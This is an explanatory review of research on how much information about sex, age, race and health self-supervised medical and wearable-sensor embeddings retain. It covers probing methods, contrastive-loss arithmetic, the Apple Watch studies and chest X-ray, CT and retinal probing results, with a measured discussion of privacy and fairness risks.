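# Sex, age and health in self-supervised embeddings: the evidence on privacy and fairness risks

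## Embeddings, sensitive attributes and the three questions at issue

An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained model, called an encoder, produces for one input, such as a scan, a heartbeat recording, a stretch of speech or a page of text. Inputs that are alike in the respects the training rewarded tend to get similar embeddings, so a hospital that wants to detect a disease can often train a small model on embeddings instead of a large one on images. Embeddings also contain information that the encoder was never given as a label. From the embedding of a chest X-ray, a simple classifier can often predict the patient's recorded sex, estimate their age, and do better than chance at guessing some of their illnesses. These are sensitive attributes, which are characteristics whose disclosure or use can harm a person. Whether their presence in an embedding actually harms anyone is a separate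 question that requires different evidence.

### From an X-ray to a prediction

RAD-DINO, for example, is a chest X-ray encoder from Microsoft that Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*. It takes an image of 518 by 518 pixels, or about 268,000 brightness values. The encoder cuts the image into 1,369 small squares, passes them through a network with 87 million adjustable parameters, and returns 768 numbers for the whole image. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, so none is reserved for heart size or bone density, and a single fact about the patient may be spread over many of them.

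Once training is over, engineers often freeze the encoder, which means that they stop changing its parameters. They then add a downstream head, a small model that turns the embedding into an answer to one question, say whether a lung has collapsed. The simplest head gives every number in the embedding a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

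Here x₁ to x₇₆₈ are the embedding, and training has to find only the 768 weights and the constant b.

People reuse embeddings mainly because it reduces the training needed. *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* (2026), a study of predicting whether head and neck cancers will spread, reports that replacing CT images with ready-made embeddings cut the number of trainable parameters from 97 million to 2,600. One embedding can also serve many heads. The documentation of Google's *CXR Foundation*, another chest X-ray encoder, lists fractures, image quality and misplaced tubes among the things a user can train a classifier to identify, each with very little extra computation. Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023) used an earlier version of that encoder to produce *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*. This release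 gives approved researchers 4,096 numbers for each X-ray in a large Boston collection, and they can train models on these numbers without specialised hardware.

Privacy rules give hospitals a second reason to use embeddings. Medical data is held by separate institutions, and *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs* (Di Salvo, Nguyen and Ledig, 2025) describes American and European privacy law as a barrier to pooling it. In the paper's design, each hospital runs the encoder on its own scans, trains a generator on the embeddings, with noise added to protect privacy, and shares only part of that generator. In other arrangements, the embeddings themselves are shared. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three parties in such a release: a custodian who holds the images and computes the embeddings, a recipient who trains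 a model for an agreed task, and an attacker who wants to learn something else about the patients. The attacker may be a recipient, such as a participating hospital that knows a sensitive attribute for its own patients and trains a classifier to predict it for patients elsewhere.

### Training an encoder without labels

Labels are scarce and expensive in medicine because a specialist usually has to supply them. Self-supervised learning avoids the need for them by making a training task out of the data. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main forms. Contrastive matching trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one image and different embeddings to different images. Masked reconstruction hides parts of an input and trains the model to fill them in. Self-distillation uses two copies of the network, a student and a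 teacher. The student receives a small crop of the image and learns to match what the teacher produces from a larger view, while the teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's. Image-text pairing brings the embedding of a scan close to that of its own report and away from those of other reports. A foundation model is a large model that has been trained in such ways on broad data and that its makers intend others to adapt to many tasks.

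RAD-DINO combines self-distillation with masking. Its developers took DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million general images, and trained it further on 838,000 chest X-rays without using any radiology reports.

The term "self-supervised" is applied loosely here. Image-text pairing depends on sentences that radiologists wrote, and Google's encoder learned partly from X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, so it is not strictly self-supervised. Researchers study these encoders alongside the others because none is trained to predict sex or age. If a classifier can still predict either attribute from the embedding, the encoder picked up that information while learning something else.

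### Probes and AUROC

The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen embeddings to predict an attribute. Researchers take embeddings of people whose sex is on record, train the probe on some of those people, and score it on the rest. All of a person's images have to go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising the person. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) split their data this way in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, which used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients, nearly four per patient. Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024) did the same in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*. They trained probes on chest CT embeddings from 10,299 people, tested them on 2,199 others, and reached an AUROC of 0.998 for sex.

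AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe for "female" gives three women scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two men scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in five of the six possible woman-man pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1.0.

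AUROC depends only on ranking, so it does not change with how common the attribute is, and it can differ sharply from accuracy. An embedding can therefore contain a good deal of information about an attribute even when a probe's accuracy is low. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe for race and tested it on images of which about 94% came from White participants. The probe ranked Black participants above others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.856, but put only 17.6% of them in the right category, since a classifier trained on such data can call almost everyone White and still make few errors.

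Two types of probe are common. The weaker is a linear probe, which has the same form as the simple head above, with one weight per number. The stronger is a small neural network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which first computes a layer of intermediate values and applies a nonlinear function to each. It can therefore pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures, such as an attribute that is present when two numbers are both high or both low. The choice of probe affects the result. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares several probes on encoders trained on paired images and text. All of them beat chance on sex and age, but for race the linear probe failed on some encoders where the MLP still worked.

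A failed linear probe does not show that the attribute is absent. Conversely, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, cites a warning from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema that a complex probe may pick out features the network itself never uses. How much this matters depends on the probe's purpose. An attacker can use any classifier that works, so the stronger probe is the fairer test for privacy. A linear probe is more suitable for testing what a linear head could pick up.

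### Encoded, exploitable, harmful

An attribute is encoded if a probe can predict it from embeddings better than chance for people who were not in the probe's training data. A successful probe shows only that the attribute is encoded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can contain information that later computation never uses. Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether the attribute is encoded, whether someone can exploit it, and whether a later model uses it to a person's disadvantage.

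Exploiting embeddings requires an attacker who has access to them and something to gain. The attacker may want to learn a withheld attribute, link two records of the same person, or find out that a person's record was in a training set. The embeddings are responsible only for what the attacker learns beyond what they could have guessed anyway. In an example from He and colleagues, X-ray embeddings are released for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many patients with that diagnosis have a chest tube, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a reasonable guess about the tube, which the paper calls imputation.

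Harmful use has two parts, use of the attribute and disadvantage to a group, and researchers measure them differently. Kim and colleagues tested for use by subtracting from the embeddings whatever a linear model could predict from the attribute, retraining the diagnostic heads, and measuring how far their AUROC fell. They tested for disadvantage by comparing performance across groups of patients. Neither measurement can replace the other, because a head may use an attribute for good clinical reasons, and a model may perform poorly for one group for reasons unrelated to whether it uses the attribute.

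Chest X-ray embeddings plainly encode sex, but the answers to the other two questions are close to no. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, probed RAD-DINO embeddings of CheXpert, a public X-ray collection from Stanford, and got an AUROC of 1.00 for sex. In the heads they trained on those embeddings, the underdiagnosis gap between the sexes (the difference in how often the model classifies ill patients as healthy) stayed near zero. Kim and colleagues found much the same with six other encoders on a different collection. The average AUROC for sex was 0.942, and removing its linear signal lowered the diagnostic heads' AUROC by less than 0.001.

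To test for exploitation, Askari and Golnari trained 200 heads, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how well an attacker could tell which patients were in that half. Patients whose sex was easier to read from the embeddings were no easier to identify as part of the training half. CheXpert already lists each patient's sex, so anyone who holds the data gains nothing by inferring it.

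These answers apply only to particular heads and a particular release. If an embedding file came without the sex column, the question of whether sex can be inferred from the embeddings would arise again. On a second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, Askari and Golnari measured gaps of up to about four percentage points to the disadvantage of women. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found that CheXzero, an image-text model that makes diagnoses without a separately trained head, wrongly classified women as healthy more often than men. This is evidence of unequal error, but it does not show whether the errors arose because the model used encoded sex.

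### Sex, age and health are different kinds of fact

A patient's sex and approximate age are often apparent in person, normally on file, and to some extent visible in the image. Yang and colleagues asked three experienced radiologists to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. A linear probe on CheXzero reached AUROCs of 0.92 for female sex, 0.94 for the 18-to-40 age group and 0.78 for Black patients.

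Sex and age are also medically useful. Radiologists consider them when they interpret an image, choose a radiation dose or plan a follow-up. Pérez-García and colleagues present it as a strength of RAD-DINO that a linear classifier can predict sex from its embeddings with 99.6% accuracy. An encoder whose embeddings contained no information about age might well be a worse medical tool.

Sensitive health information is harder to define, because the purpose of the X-ray is to find illness. It is whatever health information falls outside the agreed task. In the pneumothorax release, a chest tube reveals an invasive treatment that the recipient had no permission to learn about. Kim and colleagues probed for 20 illnesses taken from hospital diagnosis codes and detected heart failure with an AUROC of 0.774. Others cannot see an illness that a patient has not disclosed, so this weaker signal could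 expose more than a perfect prediction of sex.

At an AUROC of about 0.77, a classifier can identify roughly 70% of ill people while wrongly flagging 30% of healthy people. If 100 people in 10,000 have the illness, it flags 70 of them along with 2,970 healthy people, so only about one flagged person in 43 is ill. This is too weak to show whether a particular person is ill, but it may be useful to a company that only wants to rank many people by risk.

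"Sex" in these datasets means recorded sex, usually one of two values in a hospital file. A probe predicts that entry, which may not match every patient's anatomy or gender. Health labels are even less exact. Kim and colleagues counted an illness as present if its code appeared on any of a patient's hospital admissions, including admissions after the X-ray, and they note that such codes miss many cases of obesity and depression. Some of the patients whom a probe appears to misclassify may therefore have the illness but no code for it.

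## Why training without labels retains sex, age and health

An encoder trained without labels still has to perform a task, and information about a person's sex, age and health often helps. This is clearest in contrastive matching, where the encoder must identify which recordings belong together. Theory can quantify how much an attribute helps, and Apple has run an experiment that changed only the matching rule. The explanation is less settled for masked reconstruction and self-distillation.

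### The contrastive loss, term by term

Many contrastive methods minimise a quantity called InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Take a batch of N people with two recordings each. The encoder turns person i's recordings into embeddings hᵢ and hᵢ′, and the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ′)/τ) ].

The function sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ controls how much a difference in similarity counts. At 0.04, the value Apple used, raising a candidate's similarity by 0.1 multiplies its weight by about 12. The top of the fraction is the weight of the true partner, and the bottom is the sum of the weights of all N candidates, including the partner. The fraction is therefore, in effect, the probability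 that the encoder assigns to the true partner. The negative logarithm turns it into a penalty, which is zero only if this probability is 1.

Suppose that N is 256. An encoder that has learned nothing gives every candidate the same similarity, so the fraction is 1/256. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 8 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick one item out of 256. Now suppose that the embedding encodes only sex, and that half the people are women. The 128 candidates of the other sex get almost no weight, and the partner shares the rest equally with 127 others, so the loss falls by one bit, to 7. In a batch that is 70% male, encoding sex would lower the loss by 0.88 bits on average. Encoding four equally common age bands, spread evenly across the sexes, would lower it by two more bits, and encoding a chronic illness that one person in ten has would lower it by 0.47. Training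 adjusts the encoder's parameters to lower the loss, so it tends to produce embeddings that differ between men and women, even though the recordings aren't labelled by sex.

The 2018 paper derives a more general version of this arithmetic. The ideal score for a candidate is the ratio between how likely that recording is as the partner and how likely it is in general. Putting this ratio into the loss gives, approximately,

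I ≥ log N − L,

where I is the mutual information between the two recordings, meaning the number of bits that one provides about the other. In the example, I is at least 8 − 7 = 1 bit.

*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that this bound is loose when the recordings share more than log₂ N bits, where N is the batch size, so a batch of 256 can never demonstrate more than 8 bits. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimated mutual information more accurately but produced no better embeddings for later tasks. Counting bits therefore helps explain what the training rewards but does not measure what a particular embedding contains.

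Even if training rewards a model for encoding sex, the model may not need to encode it. If the shape of a heartbeat is enough to identify its owner among 256 people, knowing the owner's sex adds nothing. A direct test would train the model on batches that each contain only one sex, so that sex could not help tell people apart, and then check whether the embeddings still encode it. Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* by putting people of similar age, sex and body mass index (BMI) in the same batch. They report only that performance did not noticeably improve.

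### Apple's change of matching rule

In *Large-Scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023) provided an early large demonstration using Apple Watch data from consenting participants in a heart study. They trained one encoder on photoplethysmography (PPG), an optical measurement of the pulse that the watch takes automatically when the wearer is fairly still, using 19.9 million one-minute segments from 141,207 people. They trained a second encoder on 3.7 million 30-second electrocardiograms (ECGs), which 106,643 people had recorded by touching the watch with a finger of the other hand. Both encoders produce 256 numbers per segment.

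In the main version, which used a batch size of 256 as in the example above, the encoder had to match two different segments from the same person after random distortions such as added noise and cut-out stretches. PPG participants contributed data from an average of 93 days, so the two segments usually came from different days. A passing change in heart rate would seldom appear in both segments, but the person's sex would be the same, their age would be nearly the same, and a chronic illness or a daily medicine would often be present in both.

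The researchers then averaged each person's embeddings, trained linear probes on the averages, and tested the probes on people left out of the probes' training data. "Sex" here means sex assigned at birth, as reported by the participants. For comparison, the researchers also trained the encoder with the more conventional rule, which has it match two distorted copies of a single segment.

| What the probe predicts | PPG, same person | PPG, same segment | ECG, same person | ECG, same segment |
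|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUROC) | 0.993 | 0.870 | 0.951 | 0.854 |
| Age over 50 (AUROC) | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.783 |
| Age (mean error in years) | 3.19 | 6.60 | 6.33 | 9.01 |
| BMI over 30 (AUROC) | 0.918 | 0.766 | 0.797 | 0.734 |

With PPG, the chance that the probe ranks a random man and woman in the wrong order fell from 13% to 0.7%, and the mean age error halved. When the probes used single segments, the AUROC for sex still rose from 0.762 to 0.961 and the age error fell from 8.43 to 4.28 years, so averaging over many segments does not explain the gain.

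Matching copies of one segment also retained a good deal of information about sex. The two copies share the wearer's sex, but they also share everything else about that minute, so the encoder can match them in many other ways. Matching across days removes most of those alternatives, which plausibly makes sex a more useful cue. The experiment shows that the matching rule matters a great deal, but it does not isolate sex as a cue. Sex might instead become easier to read from the embedding because the encoder captures the heart and blood vessels in more detail, which helps with matching for other reasons.

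The ECG results support some caution about the account in bits. The ECG encoder reached a lower loss than the PPG encoder, so it was better at matching, but its embeddings revealed less about sex, age and BMI. A PPG encoder trained on a similar number of segments still reached 0.989 for sex, so the smaller ECG dataset does not explain the difference. Abbaspourazad and colleagues found that one person's ECGs vary less than their PPG segments, which makes the matching easier. People's ECGs may be distinctive enough that broad traits add little, or a watch ECG may contain less information about those traits, and the study does not settle which. Researchers still match recordings by person, as *PACE-ECG* (2026) does with hospital ECGs.

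### Illnesses and medicines in the pulse signal

Participants had also answered questionnaires about their diagnoses, medicines and habits. The researchers trained a linear probe for each answer and compared it with a baseline that used age, sex, BMI, race or ethnicity, and heart rate. The comparison matters because an embedding that encodes age will predict heart disease to some extent from age alone.

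| Questionnaire answer | PPG embedding | ECG embedding | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes antidepressants | 0.837 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Smokes | 0.853 | 0.729 | 0.704 |
| Takes beta-blockers | 0.801 | 0.747 | 0.685 |
| Takes anti-psychotics | 0.808 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
| Has had a depression diagnosis | 0.756 | 0.662 | 0.673 |
| Has had a diabetes diagnosis | 0.866 | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| Has had a heart failure diagnosis | 0.802 | 0.839 | 0.776 |
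| Has had a cancer diagnosis | 0.799 | 0.754 | 0.802 |

The PPG embedding beat the baseline, which used demographics and average heart rate, for nearly every answer, though often by very little. For allergies, the embedding's AUROC was 0.659 against the baseline's 0.652, and for cancer and thyroid disease the baseline was slightly ahead. The AUROCs for arthritis were also close (0.785 against 0.782), so much of the embedding's apparent ability to detect arthritis may come from detecting age. For antidepressants, the baseline performed poorly and the embedding did much better, so the pulse signal contains information about these medicines, or about the people who take them, that the baseline lacks.

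Antidepressant use was also easier to predict than depression, perhaps partly because of how the questions were worded. The questionnaire asked which medicines people were taking at the time, but whether they had ever had a diagnosis, and a past illness may not affect the pulse today. A current medicine is also more likely to be present in both segments of a pair. It is reasonable to guess that person-level matching makes illnesses and medicines easier to predict, as it does for sex, but Apple's results do not test this, because the published comparison of matching rules covers sex, age and BMI but not the questionnaire answers.

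### Methods that do not compare people

The account in bits depends on the model having to tell one person's recording from other people's, which self-distillation does not require. The student could match the teacher perfectly if both networks gave every input the same embedding, but parts of the training process, such as updating the teacher slowly, prevent this. The embeddings therefore have to differ between inputs while staying predictable across views of the same input, and a person's lasting traits meet both conditions.

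Abbaspourazad and colleagues also tested BYOL, a self-distillation method, on the same data, again pairing segments from the same person. The PPG probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 for sex and a mean age error of 3.82 years, only slightly worse than with the contrastive loss. Embeddings can therefore retain sex and age even when training doesn't compare different people, at least when each pair comes from one person.

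Image encoders usually match crops of one image, so they lack even that link between separate recordings, but they still retain sex. RAD-DINO's near-perfect score for sex may be inflated because its training included the test collection, but Askari and Golnari also obtained a linear AUROC of 0.98 with DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from general images, so its score is hard to attribute to any benefit that sex provided in matching X-rays. General features of shape and texture may be enough to separate men's chests from women's, though the study did not test this explanation.

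Wang and colleagues designed a version of masked reconstruction that offers a cleaner test. Their encoder divides a day of wrist movement into 288 five-minute pieces. During training, it must identify the true content of each hidden piece among distractors from other hidden pieces of the same day. All the candidates come from one person, so sex cannot help rule any of them out. A linear probe still predicted sex with an F1 score of 0.891 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Adding a contrastive task that matched different days of the same person raised the score only to 0.893, or to 0.903 if that task started later in training. The share of age variation that the probe explained rose from 49% to 51%, which is within the spread of the results.

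Person-level matching made much less difference here than in Apple's experiment. The researchers suggest that they had too few days per person, at most seven, and they also gave the matching task only a tenth of the total weight. Masked training had already made sex easy to predict from the embeddings, which left less to gain. It may have done so because sex and age help to predict hidden stretches of the day, even when they cannot directly rule out a distractor. Testing this would require removing the information about sex and checking whether reconstruction got worse.

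Some theory supports the idea that masked training groups similar people together. In *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider two inputs whose visible parts differ but whose hidden parts are the same. The decoder, which fills in the hidden parts, has to produce the same output from both embeddings. The proof assumes that the decoder can be run roughly in reverse, in which case the two embeddings have to be similar. Reconstruction therefore pulls such inputs together without any explicit pairs. This result concerns similarity in general, not sex, age or health. For it to explain why embeddings retain sex, for example, the hidden parts of men's recordings would have to resemble those of other men's recordings more often than those of women's. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (2023) objects that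 earlier arguments of this kind rest on assumptions, and proposes that masked training mainly aligns patches within one image. If so, the link to traits of the whole person is weaker.

Other results are consistent with retention but do little to explain it. *STST-JEPA* (2026) describes an encoder for brain-wave recordings, trained to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of the signal. The balanced accuracy of its sex probe (the average of the accuracies for men and women) rose from 0.52 to 0.891 during training. The study's other probes started at exactly chance, which suggests that the probes were being trained alongside the encoder, so the encoder may not account for the whole rise. *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models* (2026) reports only slight clustering by age in a masked-reconstruction model of the pulse, but this finding comes from a two-dimensional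 plot, which can hide information that a probe would find.

### Overlearning in supervised models

Models trained with labels can also retain sensitive attributes. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) coined the term "overlearning" for when a model trained for one simple purpose also learns to recognise sensitive attributes outside that purpose. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the numbers in the network's last internal layer. The second classifier was right 62.2% of the time, against 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. Race was almost unrelated to sex in this dataset, so it could hardly have served as a proxy for the label.

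They found the same with health records. They trained a network on 112 features, not including age, to predict whether patients scored above zero on the Charlson index, an estimate of mortality risk. A classifier using the network's last layer put 32.5% of patients in the correct one of nine age bands, compared with 16.0% for always guessing the most common band. Age and the index were somewhat correlated, so part of the age information may have been useful for predicting the index.

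In another experiment, Song and Shmatikov trained the face network on people of a single race and then tested it on four. Race could not have helped the network classify the training faces, since they all shared the same one, yet the second classifier still predicted race with about 61% to 62% accuracy. An attribute can evidently become readable without being useful during training. They conjecture that complex data leads networks to learn general features even for simple tasks, and that these features also distinguish other attributes. The same could be true of DINOv2 and chest X-rays. If so, the reward for matching explains why so much more can be read from Apple's person-level encoder than from its segment-level one, but attributes would still be readable to some degree without any reward.

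Self-supervised training may retain even more of this information than supervised training does. He and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, trained encoders of both kinds on the face dataset used in the overlearning study. A small neural network predicted race with 70.1% accuracy from the contrastive embeddings and 42.2% from those of the encoder trained to classify sex, which is no better than always guessing the most common race. Their explanation is that supervised training separates the classes it has to predict and mixes up the rest, whereas contrastive training keeps whatever distinguishes one image from another.

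The 42.2% is hard to reconcile with the 62.2% that Song and Shmatikov had obtained from a supervised model on the same faces. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, and the gap remains unexplained. If the higher figure is more typical, the advantage of contrastive training on this dataset is closer to 8 percentage points than 28. He and Zhang also found contrastive encoders more revealing on three collections of scene photographs, where the attack also worked on supervised encoders. The evidence that contrastive encoders reveal more is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much more they reveal. None of these comparisons involved medical data.

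More recent work has not filled that gap. A suitable experiment would train encoders with several objectives on the same scans, then probe each one for sex, age and illness. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) used contrastive, supervised and image-report training on the same chest X-rays, but they measured differences in error rates between groups, not what the embeddings encode. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) includes a supervised encoder that also reveals sex, but the models it compares differ in more than their training objective.

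### What theory guarantees

One result holds for every training method. An encoder computes an embedding from its input alone, so the embedding cannot contain more information about a person's sex than the input did. If A is the attribute, X the recording and Z the embedding, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

By the data-processing inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies to probes of language models, releasing an embedding in place of a scan cannot in principle reveal more about the patient. However, the inequality sets no minimum on how much information the embedding keeps, and it does not require the encoder to discard any. It also applies to each input separately. Apple's probes did better with a person's averaged embeddings than with single ones because many recordings contain more information than one.

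An embedding can still make an attribute far easier to predict. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives the example of BERT, a language model whose embeddings contain exactly the same information as the original sentences but are much more useful to later models. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to extract an answer, so it treats an encrypted message as being as informative as the plain text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this encryption example to explain an alternative to mutual information.

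That alternative comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It fixes a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and defines the usable information as

I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | X).

The first term is the smallest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing the input, and the second is the smallest error when the predictor sees the input. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the terms is ordinary mutual information, which processing the input cannot increase. Processing can increase the difference when V contains only simple predictors.

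A one-minute PPG segment in Apple's study contains 15,360 numbers, from four optical channels sampled 64 times a second. A segment can start at any point in the heartbeat, so the same position in the list may hold a peak for one person and a trough for another, which makes a weighted sum of the raw values poorly suited to the data. The encoder reduces the segment to 256 numbers, and a weighted sum of these can separate men from women almost perfectly. The encoder adds no information about sex, but it lets someone with the embeddings and a modest set of labelled examples infer sex without designing a model of the pulse. He and Zhang found that attacks on contrastive embeddings also needed little labelled data. In most cases, an attacker with a tenth of the labelled examples still did better than one who used the full set against a supervised encoder, and attack networks deeper than three layers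 generally brought no improvement.

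## Probing studies of medical images

Neural networks can tell a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists have generally assumed they themselves cannot do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on images labelled with patients' self-reported race. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms, and X-ray and CT performance remained high at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. The study shows that the images contain information about race. It did not probe an encoder trained for another purpose, which might discard that information.

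*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, includes a true probe. The team trained a network to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection of 371,858 X-rays from 65,079 patients, then froze it and trained a new final layer, in effect a linear probe, to predict race. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for a network trained on race from the start. The disease network therefore kept a good deal of information about race, but either lost some or stored it in a form that a linear layer could not use.

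*Fairness of AI Models in Vector Embedded Chest X-Ray Datasets* suggests that "reduced demographic signals" in embeddings may make diagnosis fairer, while later studies stress how much demographic information remains. These findings may be compatible, because an embedding can reveal less demographic information than the image and still reveal a lot.

### Chest CT and X-ray embeddings

The CT study by Zheng and colleagues shows how much a probe's score depends on who is in the dataset. They used scans from the National Lung Screening Trial and embeddings from Google's CT Foundation model. Their linear probe for sex was almost perfect. Their age probe had a root mean square error of 3.8 years, but ages in the test set had a standard deviation of only 5.1 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have given an error of 5.1 years. The probe therefore explained 1 − (3.8/5.1)², or about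 44%, of the variation in age.

The study could hardly test how well race can be predicted, since nearly all its test images came from White participants. If each person in the test set contributed about the same number of images, the overall AUROC of 0.878 for race depends on only about 130 people from all other groups.

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* offers a better test of race and shows how much the choice of probe matters. It covers six encoders trained with CLIP, which pairs images with text, on X-rays and in some cases other medical images. The researchers took 8,950 images from the MIMIC-CXR test set, split them by patient, and trained three probes on each encoder's embeddings: a linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the closest embeddings.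 The table shows the mean AUROCs.

| Encoder | Sex, linear | Sex, nearest neighbours | Sex, MLP | Race, linear | Race, nearest neighbours | Race, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
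| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

For race, the nearest-neighbour classifier was close to chance on five of the six encoders, while the MLP reached 0.67 to 0.80 on all six. This is probably because a nearest-neighbour classifier compares whole embeddings. Two X-rays may be close because the patients have the same illness, a similar build or the same posture, and these similarities can outweigh a small difference related to race. A trained probe such as the MLP can learn to ignore them. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear separation by sex, race or age, although the MLP could predict all three.

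The linear scores are harder to interpret. MedCLIP scored 0.59 for sex with a linear probe and 0.94 with an MLP, which could mean that its embeddings encode sex in a way no weighted sum can capture, or that the linear probe was poorly trained. Yang and colleagues' linear probe on CheXzero reached 0.92 for sex on X-rays from the same collection, while this study's reached only 0.75. Poor training may explain that gap too, or it may arise because Yang and colleagues used the model's penultimate layer. Linear probes also sometimes outperform MLPs. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* found that, for predicting disease from CT scans, logistic regression (a linear probe) beat every MLP tested on MedImageInsight embeddings, by 0.014.

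Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) extended the list of attributes probed in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*. They embedded X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert with Google's CXR Foundation, which represents each image with 1,376 numbers, and BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical image-text model that uses 512. They trained MLP probes with ten-fold cross-validation, keeping each patient's images in the same fold. The probes could predict age, sex, ethnicity and type of health insurance. Askari and Golnari's linear probes on BiomedCLIP embeddings of CheXpert reached AUROCs of 0.89 for sex, 0.78 for age and 0.68 for race.

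Insurance type is not a physical trait, so a probe can predict it only through something correlated with it. The most obvious candidate is age, since most Americans over 65 have Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Illness, poverty and the ward where the patient was X-rayed could also contribute. A score for insurance type therefore shows only that an attacker could guess it from the embedding. Researchers would need a baseline like the one in Apple's study to find out whether the embedding adds anything beyond age.

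### Retinal photographs and tissue slides

RETFound, an encoder for retinal photographs, learned by reconstructing images. In *REECAP*, Shilova, Sens and colleagues (2025) used it to study ageing in 52,742 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A linear probe on the original embeddings predicted age with a mean error of 3.40 years. The team then retrained the encoder to arrange its embeddings by age, which lowered the error only to 2.86 years.

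UK Biobank participants vary more in age than those in the CT study. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean age of 57.3 years and a standard deviation of 8.2 years for participants with retinal photographs. Guessing the mean for everyone would give an average error of roughly 6.5 to 7 years, so the probe about halved the error.

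Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained their own encoder to recognise individual eyes across photographs taken with different cameras, using images from the Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch population study. Probes of its embeddings scored 0.704 for sex, 0.751 for decade of age and 0.775 for the camera that took the picture, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The embeddings still differed by camera, even though the encoder was trained to match eyes across cameras.

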